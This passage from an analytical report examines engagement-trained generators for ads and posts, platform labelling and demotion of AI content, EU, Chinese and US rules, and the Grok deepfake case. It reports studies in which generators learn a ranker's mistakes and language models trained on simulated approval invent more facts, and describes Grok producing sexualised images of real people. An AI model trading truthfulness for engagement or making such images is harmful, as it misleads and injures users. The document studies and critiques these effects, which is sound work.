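Predicting the codes takes about a tenth of a second, but making the video takes about three minutes. The system therefore stores finished videos under their codes. If a user's predicted codes match a stored video, the user sees it at once. Otherwise, they see the nearest match while the system queues a new video. The system therefore makes videos for a predicted taste that many people may share, not for one person at the moment they open the app.

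The reward for the video agents looks like this:

reward = user response − λ₁ × shortfall in interest match − λ₂ × shortfall in video quality

User response combines clicks, likes, saves and purchases with the predictions of Kuaishou's own ranking models, because real responses are too rare and arrive too slowly to train on alone. Each shortfall is zero once a video reaches a minimum score, or floor, so only user response counts for a video that clears both floors. The floors are high, at 1.1 standard deviations above the model's average before this stage of training. If videos keep falling short, training raises λ₁ or λ₂ to increase the penalty.

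Neither floor covers truthfulness or the user's welfare. Interest match measures whether the video fits the script and the predicted codes. Video quality covers how the picture looks, whether the sound fits it, and whether subtitles and effects work. A polished ad that made a false health claim to a worried parent could pass both and earn a high reward if the parent clicked. Kuaishou may review ads separately, but this reward would not train the generator to avoid such claims.

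Using the ranker's predictions as a reward can also teach the generator the ranker's mistakes. If the ranker overrates a style of video, the generator is rewarded for producing that style, even if viewers don't care for it. The source bias found in some search models would be a mistake of this kind. Real clicks should eventually correct such mistakes, but predictions are much more plentiful.

The main result is a 1.87% rise in advertising revenue. The table shows how much each version of the system improved on two earlier recommenders.

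| System | Gain over the older recommender | Gain over the generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender | 3.526% | – |
| With the new codes, still choosing existing videos | 4.460% | 0.902% |
| Full system, with generated videos | 5.462% | 1.870% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the entire 1.87% revenue gain to generated video. But their new codes alone raised revenue by 0.902%, before the system generated anything. Dividing 1.01870 by 1.00902 leaves a gain of about 0.96% for the generated videos, and the other column gives the same result. That gain also includes the effect of the new reward training, which they added in the same step.

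One per cent of a large platform's advertising revenue is a lot of money, so the company has a clear reason to continue. But the result is hard to assess from outside because Cheng and colleagues don't report how long the test ran, how many users it covered or its margin of error. They also don't report whether users were happier with the ads. The 20 people who judged the videos in a separate comparison were engineers, product managers and advertising clients.

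### A reward for human standards on TikTok

ByteDance has built a similar loop for ads on TikTok, and it rewards something besides clicks. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model that chooses among more than a dozen strategies for turning an advertiser's material into a video. It might put new music on an existing clip, recombine several clips, or generate new footage with Seedance. One strategy retrieves ads that have done very well and adapts their storyline to the new product. TikTok's mass posters also copy successful formats, but they have only public view counts to work from, while ByteDance has the full data.

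To learn from clicks, Bu and colleagues first had to remove the effect of ranking. A video that the ranker shows to keen shoppers will get more clicks than an equally good one that it shows to everyone else. They set aside some of TikTok's traffic, made 12 videos for each product and showed them to users at random instead of ranking them. They counted only videos with at least 1,000 views.

One month of this traffic produced a million pairs of videos, each containing the best and worst performers in a group. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the better performer 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% for one that judged each video separately.

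Bu and colleagues trained the second reward model on human judgments. ByteDance's advertising experts set criteria for a good video, including logic, consistency with the product and whether it grabs attention. Three people compared each pair of videos, and the researchers kept 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. They use the model's score to catch clickbait and visual glitches that a click reward could miss.

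This model agreed with human judges on 69.5% of new pairs, but it picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time. Human judgements of quality therefore hardly predict clicks among these ads. Bu and colleagues suggest that most of the videos were already good enough, so other factors decided which got more clicks.

They then trained the generator with each reward alone and with a mixture. The table shows how often the two reward models scored the resulting videos above those the generator made before any reward training. A rate of 50% means no change.

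| Training reward | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human standards only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| 60% clicks, 40% human standards | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on clicks alone did not make the videos worse by human standards, but it hardly improved them. Adding human standards lowered predicted clicks by only half a point and raised quality by about four points. At least on this measure, a platform can add a second goal with little loss on the first. The win rates are probably too high in every row, because the judges are the same models that supplied the rewards.

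In a live test, reward training raised click-through rates by 2.72% and the share of clicks that led to a sale by 2.63%. Advertiser value, which weights each sale by the advertiser's bid, rose by 9.61%. Bu and colleagues give no margins of error. They ran the test on traffic that skips ranking, so the results measure how appealing the videos are but not how far TikTok's ordinary ranking would spread them.

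Consistency with the product is the closest any of these three systems comes to rewarding truthfulness. It can penalise a video that shows the wrong item, but the judges are given only what the advertiser supplied, so they can't catch a false claim in the advertiser's own description. None of the three accounts for user welfare, so an ad that persuades someone to buy something they later regret counts as a success.

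### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model on an audience's approval makes it less truthful. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that drives everyone to sacrifice what they value. The experiment covered sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, but the audiences were simulated.

In their social media experiment, El and Zou asked two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write posts about 1,024 news articles. The models were told to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Each model wrote two posts per article, and twenty simulated users, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they would like without seeing the article. Each user had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

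El and Zou then trained the models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to write more like the posts that the majority preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each simulated user thought of the two posts. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles.

In the best-known result, Qwen trained with text feedback gained 7.5% in engagement, while its disinformation rose by 188.6%. The 7.5% means that the trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's, where 50% would be a tie, not that they got 7.5% more likes. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024.

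El and Zou identified disinformation by asking GPT-4o whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. In their example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. The test catches such errors, but it misses invented quotes and false explanations that contain no numbers. It would also flag a correct number that the article left out.

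### How well the result holds up

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the share of posts with invented numbers for both audiences.

| Model | Simulated audience | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
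| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

Invented numbers became more common in three of the eight cases and less common in five. The headline figure comes from the case with the largest rise. Llama's posts won more comparisons after training and contained fewer invented numbers in all four of its cases, so training on approval doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful.

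The "before training" column shows another problem. The simulated audience has no part in writing the posts, so an untrained model should have the same rate in both of its rows, but Qwen's rates differ by a full percentage point and Llama's by nearly two. The likely reason is chance variation between batches of posts, which El and Zou's margins of error don't capture because they come from running the judge three times. Qwen's rise of about three points under text feedback is probably too large to be chance alone, but several of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

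The check on the judge was also small. People reviewed 20 social media posts and agreed with GPT-4o on 18. When the judge flags only 2% to 8% of posts, even a low false alarm rate could account for many of the flags, and 20 posts are too few to estimate that rate.

Other parts of the experiment gave more consistent results. Populist language in election statements rose in all eight cases, though only from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen with the first audience. Misleading sales pitches also became more common in all eight, but from starting rates of only 1% to 2.5%. A model may learn a more forceful tone more easily than it learns to invent facts.

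Real people may also respond differently from simulated ones. El and Zou checked this for sales, where people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that simulated approval of product descriptions can carry over to people. They did not test the social media posts on people, and they point out that real users could recognise a fabrication from their own knowledge and penalise it. Real platforms also have corrections and reports, which the simulation left out.

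The simulation was realistic in that its users, like many people scrolling through a feed, saw only the post and not the article behind it, so they couldn't reward accuracy even if they valued it. The models had been told to stay faithful to the facts and were trained with only a single pass over the data. A company that trained for months would put much more pressure on its models to win engagement. It would also have more ways to counter the effect, such as a reward for accuracy, which El and Zou did not test.

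### What companies have not measured

The production trials show that companies can train generators on engagement and earn more from them. All three trials involved advertisements, where the advertiser is responsible for the claims and a click is close to what they are paying for. No company appears to have published a similar trial for ordinary posts. There is little technical reason for the difference, since Cheng and colleagues designed their script-writing model to work without product information.

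Evidence that such training reduces truthfulness comes only from simulations, where the effect depends on the model and audience. Meta could test this on AdLlama with data it already has, by giving AdLlama and the imitation-trained model the same product descriptions and asking fact-checkers who don't know which model wrote which ad to look for false claims. To reliably detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of ads with false claims, it would need about 3,800 ads from each model, far fewer than the 640,000 variations produced in the 2024 trial.

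The effect of repeated training is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in one round, and Bu and colleagues report one sequence of training. Kuaishou updates its models regularly, but Cheng and colleagues published only one comparison with the old system. To find out whether the ads get better or worse over many rounds, a company would have to keep every version of its generator and compare the versions' output over a year or more.

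None of the trials included a question about whether users were glad to have seen what the generator made for them. Altman's six-month question for Sora would have been a reasonable start. OpenAI announced the app's closure six days before anyone had used it for six months.

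## Labels, reduced reach and user controls

Platforms can also label generated posts, recommend them less, stop paying for them, remove them, or let users ask for fewer of them, all without changing any generator. Nearly all of these measures require the platform to know which posts are generated, and it often doesn't.

### How a platform finds out

The cheapest labelling method is creator disclosure, in which the person posting a video ticks a box to say that AI made it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require disclosure for realistic content, while X makes it optional.

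A platform can also look for provenance data, information attached to a file that records how it was made. Many generators now add it to each file. The best-known format is Content Credentials, a kind of signed metadata that TikTok began using in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Some generators also hide a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, in the image itself. Metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot, and a watermark helps only platforms that have the tool to read it.

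Detection software analyzes the picture or sound itself, so it works on files with no record attached, but it makes mistakes. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026. Creators can remove labels it applies, but not those based on firmer evidence.

A label can mislead even when the signal behind it is correct. In 2024 Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on content with only minor AI edits, surprising many people who had posted it, and Meta changed the label to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

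### How many generated posts carry a label

In their study of automated TikTok accounts, Stanusch and colleagues checked about 25,000 posts from accounts that published only generated content.

| What the post carried | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| No label or disclosure | 55.40% |
| Label added by the creator | 30.34% |
| A mention of AI in the caption | 11.71% |
| TikTok's own label | 1.38% |
| A hidden mark, apparently meaning "not AI" | 1.17% |

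Stanusch and colleagues interpret the hidden mark as a sign that TikTok's system had checked the post and wrongly cleared it. The table doesn't support their figure of 95% for the system's accuracy. If they are right about the mark, the system got 347 right and 293 wrong among posts whose creators had disclosed nothing, and it gave no visible result for nearly 14,000 other such posts.

Only 10% of the creators labelled their posts consistently, and 29.6% never labelled them. A few removed the AI hashtags from a video for a day and then put them back, so they may have been testing whether disclosure reduced their views.

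Platforms now do more of the labelling. In AI Forensics' June 2025 search of TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found that creators had added all but one of the labels. By August 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them from an empty account, and checked for labels a day later. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of the 8 videos it received. Fifteen of the files carried provenance signals that free tools could read, so the platforms failed to label many posts that they could have detected. TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, although OpenAI's tools attach the Content Credentials that TikTok says it reads.

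YouTube missed OpenAI's video too. In March, YouTube had recognised everything from OpenAI's models in Indicator's upload test, according to IPTC, the standards body for news metadata. One video is weak evidence, but it suggests that a platform's detection can get worse.

The platforms also stripped most of the provenance signals while processing the uploads. As a result, someone who downloads a generated clip from one platform and reposts it on another often uploads a file with no record of its origin, even without meaning to hide anything.

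Labelling is weaker on the posts where deception matters most. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts through keyword searches in late August 2026 and coded 500 of them by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches for subjects such as war, floods and Trump. The coders judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated images or video that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way because the sample is so small. The 33% is also probably too high, because the 43 leave out any fake that fooled both the platform and the coders.

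### What a label does to engagement

If labels lower engagement, they also slow the spread of generated posts, even if the platform does nothing else. The best evidence that they do comes from TikTok. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared posts from before and after TikTok made disclosure compulsory. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* and covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Disclosure was associated with 7% to 8% fewer likes and 7% fewer comments and shares combined.

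Carney and colleagues ran eight experiments to find out why disclosing AI use lowered engagement. Disclosure weakened viewers' sense of a personal bond with the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had put in less effort. The drop in engagement was not caused by viewers thinking the post was worse. It disappeared when using the AI tool seemed to take skill, as with some Photoshop filters.

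In the toy model of the feedback loop, a 7% drop in engagement per view means an r of 0.93. If generated posts start with 20% of exposure and all carry a label, their share falls to about 11% after ten rounds. If only half carry a label, their share falls only to about 16%, and two thirds of the generated posts that people still see are unlabelled, so partial labelling favours producers who don't disclose.

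Other researchers have found little or no drop in reach or engagement. Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant link between labels and reach among the automated accounts. Tubefilter (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which labels barely changed engagement, and the literature review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes similar results for labels that disclose only a post's AI origin. Carney and colleagues' explanation could account for some of this. Viewers have no bond with an account that posts the same video many times a day, so a label can't weaken one. If that explanation is right, labels hurt mass producers less than human creators who use AI.

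An experiment at Copenhagen Business School suggests much larger effects. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen reports that almost 700 people saw identical posts with different labels. For emotional posts, a label saying the content was AI-generated lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points, and one saying it was AI-enhanced lowered it by about 24. For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

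People in an experiment are much more likely to notice a label than people scrolling through a feed. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, says that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to miss, and cites a Meta figure that only about 0.006% of users engaged with them. That figure probably counts clicks. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* records a view whenever a label appears on screen and counts clicks separately, so the 0.006% doesn't measure how many people read the label.

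Platforms have a motive to make AI labels discreet, since noticeable labels may reduce engagement. Of the labels Rijsbosch and colleagues found, 40% on Instagram and 18% on YouTube were visible only when someone opened the post's description. TikTok and X showed all of theirs directly. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would make its labels more prominent and put them on top of the video in Shorts.

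Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and they doubted true claims that came with a labelled image. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues coded, 29 of the 400 posts on risky subjects, or about 7%, were deepfakes without a platform label. A viewer who trusted unlabelled posts could have mistaken these for real.

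### Meta's rule of 2 December 2026

Under a rule that took effect on 2 December 2026, Meta stops recommending realistic generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram if it detects them and they have no label. Meta says it will notify creators "that their content's reach is limited" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Creators can then add the label or ask for a review.

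EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that a restricted post disappears from Instagram's Explore section, suggested Reels and the recommended posts in the main feed, so it may reach only people who already follow the account. An account that breaks the rule repeatedly can lose recommendations altogether. The rule now also covers still images, which Meta had previously exempted. Users may also see a notice before posting if their file contains signs of AI.

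The rule follows a narrower one from August, when Instagram stopped recommending profiles built around an AI-generated person unless the account disclosed this. Bell (2026) noted in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the August rule did not cover other kinds of slop.

The December rule makes distribution depend on how a post was made, unlike the weights in X's published score. But Meta says the label does not reduce reach, so a labelled post competes on the same terms as a human-made one. The rule also does not affect obviously artificial content, such as the AI-animated fruit dramas that Harrison Dupré mentions. The toddlers, animals and cartoons that filled TikTok's most-viewed automated accounts would keep their reach on Instagram if they were clearly stylised or if their makers labelled them.

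Whether creators will label depends on what they lose either way. Let L be the share of its recommended audience that a post loses because of the label, and q the chance that the platform detects an unlabelled post and stops recommending it:

- with a label, the post keeps 1 − L of its audience;
- without one, it keeps 1 − q on average.

A creator can expect a larger audience by labelling a post when q, the chance that Meta catches an unlabelled post, is greater than L, the share of the audience lost to the label. If a label reduces the audience by 7%, Meta needs to catch only about one unlabelled post in fourteen for labelling to be the better choice. The real threshold is higher, because a creator whom Meta catches can add the label and regain some of the audience. The penalty for repeated violations lowers the threshold.

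Snapchat has chosen a stricter rule and will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, according to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026). If Snapchat acts on creators' own labels, a labelled video loses all of its recommended audience and an unlabelled one keeps 1 − q of it, so creators always do better by hiding their use of AI unless Snapchat adds a further penalty for hiding it.

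For someone who posts fake news footage, L is close to 1, because the video is worthless once viewers know it is fake. These producers will leave out the label and try to lower q, for example by re-recording the clip to remove its metadata. Meta's rule therefore probably adds labels mainly to posts whose makers never meant to deceive anyone. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram admits its systems can't identify every generated post.

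Raising q by relying more on detection software would also flag more human work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled realistic posts are generated, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the other 900. It would then restrict 98 posts, including 18 made by people. Creators can ask for a review, but most posts get their audience within a day or two, so a slow review does little to help them.

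Meta already demoted or removed many generated posts. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, 9.31% of the moderation decisions that Instagram reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of those decisions removed or demoted the post. The database doesn't show how many generated posts Instagram missed, and the new rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

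### Cutting pay and removing channels

Platforms can also withhold income from producers. YouTube's inauthentic-content policy denies advertising income to mass-produced and repetitive videos. Hutchinson reports that X has limited payments for AI deepfakes. Such rules matter most to producers who depend on platform payments, such as YouTube's slop-only channels. They don't affect the Vietnamese-run Facebook pages that earned money on outside websites, or companies that use generated videos to sell their own products.

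In January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Kapwing had counted 278 slop-only channels a few months earlier, so even if all 16 were in that count, YouTube removed only about 6% of those 278 channels.

Critics say that YouTube's crackdown has also hit legitimate "faceless" creators, who never appear on camera and often use a voice-over. The complaint is plausible, since a human-made documentary with stock footage and a narrator can look much like a generated one, and a strict posting schedule can look automated. But complaints aren't enough to establish how often this happens. YouTube could publish the number of channels it terminates under the policy and the share it restores on appeal.

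Removing an account also harms a human creator, who may lose years of work, far more than a mass poster, who can open another the same day.

### Letting users choose

User controls avoid some of these problems, because the platform doesn't have to decide for everyone. Since November 2025, TikTok has let users ask for more or less generated content. Pinterest has a similar setting, and LinkedIn lets people report comments as AI slop, according to Hutchinson. In October 2026, Facebook began letting users adjust their feeds with written instructions, as MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports.

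None of these companies appears to have published a test of whether its control works. The Next Web cites Kapwing's count of 59% to suggest that TikTok's measures haven't reduced the slop that new users see, but a control that users have to switch on can't change what TikTok shows to people who haven't used it. The closest evidence is the audit by Kaplan's team, in which TikTok's "Not Interested" button sharply reduced how much of a topic appeared, but not always permanently.

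TikTok's setting can remove only the posts that TikTok recognises as generated. Suppose 59% of a feed is generated and TikTok recognises 45% of those videos, roughly the share that carried a label or disclosure in the AI Forensics data. If a user asked for no generated videos and TikTok removed all the ones it recognised, 44% of the remaining feed would still be generated, and the user could reasonably think the setting was broken.

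Outsiders could measure the setting's effect by cloning an account with Kaplan's method, turning the setting down on one copy and counting the generated videos in both feeds.

User reports like those LinkedIn collects have a different weakness, which is that readers often mistake human work for AI. A button that lowered a post's reach would therefore punish some people for writing in a style that readers associate with chatbots, and rivals could use it against each other. If LinkedIn uses the reports only to train its detection software, the software would make the same mistakes.

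### Deezer and the limits of exclusion

The French music service Deezer has gone further than most social platforms. It runs its own detector on new music, tags fully generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The Next Web reports that Deezer flags more than 20,000 of these tracks a day. According to Deezer's figures for 2025, they made up more than a quarter of daily uploads but only about 0.5% of listening.

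The exclusion may not be the reason for that gap, because the two percentages measure different things. Uploads are new tracks, while people listen to music from every decade. If tracks from the past year drew a tenth of all listening, a quarter of them were generated, and the generated ones were played as often as the rest, generated tracks would get only 2.5% of listening even without the exclusion.

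Exclusion from recommendations probably explains only part of the fivefold gap between 2.5% and 0.5%. If recommendations supplied 30% of listening, keeping generated tracks out of them would directly cut those tracks' listening by about 30%, to 1.75%. The rest of the gap would need other causes. Most generated tracks have no fans who search for them and no record company to promote them, and listeners may like them less. Recommendations also create fans who later search for an artist, so the total effect of exclusion could be larger than the direct cut. The 0.5% may overstate real listening, since some uploaders use bots to play their own tracks and collect the royalties.

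Deezer could settle much of this by recommending a small random sample of generated tracks again and comparing them with new tracks by equally unknown human artists.

The same exclusion would have a much larger effect on TikTok or Instagram Reels, where a new account has hardly any followers and gets nearly all its views from recommendations. It would also be harder to carry out, because Deezer looks for fully generated tracks, while a social platform has to judge clips that mix real footage, generated scenes and a synthetic voice.

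## Whether to govern generation and distribution together

Many platform rules on generated posts, including Meta's limit on unlabelled ones, are policies that the company can drop at any time. Governments have begun to add binding rules. Most of these give one set of duties to companies that make generators and another to companies that run feeds, although the same post passes through both.

### Europe's two laws

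The EU's AI Act covers the making of generated content. Under its Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, providers (the companies that put a generator on the market) must ensure that its output carries a machine-readable mark and that software can detect it as generated. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Large companies that break the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

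Deployers, who use a generator in a professional capacity, must also tell viewers when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. Deployers include anyone who regularly earns money from such posts, so the rule should cover many people who mass-post fake news footage. It doesn't cover people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity, or the obviously artificial cartoons and animals that many automated accounts post.

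According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only spreads other people's generated content is not a deployer, so the Act's duties for deployers do not apply to it. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but the Act does not require them to. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

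Feeds come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), better known as the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, from their service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". They must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

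Article 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to reduce the risks they find. It suggests a long list of measures, one of which is marking realistic generated media, so the DSA covers generated content, but only through one option among many. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists further duties, including independent audits and a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

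The Commission has already used the DSA against engagement ranking. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and personalised feed broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok calling this "categorically false". On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding on "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that this finding affects other very large platforms with similar feeds. It concerns the sequence of videos, so it would apply equally to filmed and generated ones.

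Rules that depend on the type of content are easier to get around. The DSA bans ads targeted at minors through profiling, but it counts a post as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* ran three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one minor and one adult, for ten days and classified 7,095 videos. The minors' formal ads showed no sign of profiling. Other commercial videos, such as paid partnerships, matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal ads matched the adults'. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of this effect reliably, but the ordinary recommender was clearly targeting commercial content at minors through profiling, which the law forbids the advertising system to do. A rule limited to "deepfakes" or to one company's generator could leave a similar gap.

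### Access to the data

Article 40 of the DSA requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. In principle, researchers could use it to get the list of posts a platform considered for each user, which the missing amplification experiment needs. But Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data" and that platforms read the word narrowly, as predefined, aggregated sets of numbers. On that reading, a platform could refuse to provide the list because it doesn't keep one.

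The Commission has enforced this article once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, inadequate advertising transparency and poor data access for researchers. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for advertising transparency and researcher access, and gave the company six months to carry it out. That deadline falls in mid-January 2027.

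### Where the two laws meet

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act brought it closer to the DSA. They made the AI Office, a Commission body, the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems that are part of a very large platform. For such systems, the DSA's risk assessment comes first, and the officials who enforce the DSA can ask the AI Office for its opinion. But officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and a company that expects enforcement action has little reason to agree.

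The arrangement also fits poorly when a platform builds in another firm's generator, because the AI Office supervises the firm that made it while national authorities supervise the platform's own use of it. Separate generators can come under the DSA only if they fit one of its categories. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls this classification odd and attributes it partly to the DSA's lack of a category for large AI platforms.

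### China, California and US courts

China comes closest to joint regulation. Its 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation define the technology to include both ranking and generation. They require services to let users turn off personalised recommendations, and they forbid algorithms that induce addiction. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, require consent from anyone whose face or voice is edited.

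China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover both generators and the platforms that distribute their output. The generator must put a record in the file's metadata, and the platform must check for it. The platform labels the post as generated if it finds a record, as possibly generated if there is no record but the user says the post is generated, and as suspected if it only detects signs of AI. It also adds its own name and a content number to the metadata so that others can trace the file's path.

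California regulated generators first. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed these duties to 2 August 2026 and extended the law to large platforms from 1 January 2027. Sites that host generative models must also stop knowingly offering systems that leave out the disclosures.

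The table compares what a platform must do under each law when a user uploads a generated file.

| Law | Platform's duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None, unless the platform also makes or uses the generator | – |
| EU DSA (very large platforms) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 2023 |
| China's labelling measures | Check the metadata, label the post and add its own record | September 2025 |
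| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images, including generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown | May 2026 |
| California's AB 853 | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a platform to rank generated posts differently, and American law makes it hard to impose such a rule. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for content that other people provide, but courts disagree on whether it also protects recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after trying a "blackout challenge". The Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and held that Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking.

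The First Amendment sets a separate limit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated curating a feed under the platform's own content standards as protected speech. It left open whether that protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior, and engagement-ranked feeds come close to that description.

Generators probably have less protection under Section 230, because the statute counts anyone who helps create content as a provider of it. A company that both generates a post and recommends it could therefore be liable for generating it but protected for recommending it. Lawsuits can still change platform design. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits for US teenagers as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement, according to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

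### The Grok case

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought X in March 2025, so the platform and its generator have had the same owner since. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people. They typically tagged the chatbot under someone's photo, and Grok posted the altered picture as a public reply. One request was therefore enough to make the image and publish it where the victim's followers could see it.

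Users asked Grok to undress people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so "about 23,000" would be more accurate. In January X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and then announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

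Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual DSA risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One question is whether X sent the Commission a risk report before launching Grok's functions. On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation it had opened in December 2023 to cover all systemic risks of X's recommender systems. This includes X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, according to SCL's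 *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

In this case, Grok is therefore both the generator that made the images and the basis of the ranker that chooses posts. The Commission is investigating both under the same law, but it describes the investigations as parallel, and its announcement does not mention testing how the generator and ranker work together.

The Grok investigation was still open at the beginning of December 2026. X's 2026 risk report acknowledges that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the report mostly treats such images as something people make elsewhere and bring to X.

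The EU also regulates generators directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and systems that could foreseeably produce such material and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that, on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. The images of January 2026 predate the ban, so the Commission is judging X under the DSA.

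The case is strong evidence that building a generator into a social network can quickly cause serious harm. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the images appeared in replies and the Commission's announcement doesn't include how many people saw them through the ranked feed. An unranked network with the same chatbot might have caused much of the same harm.

### Four answers

#### Govern ranking

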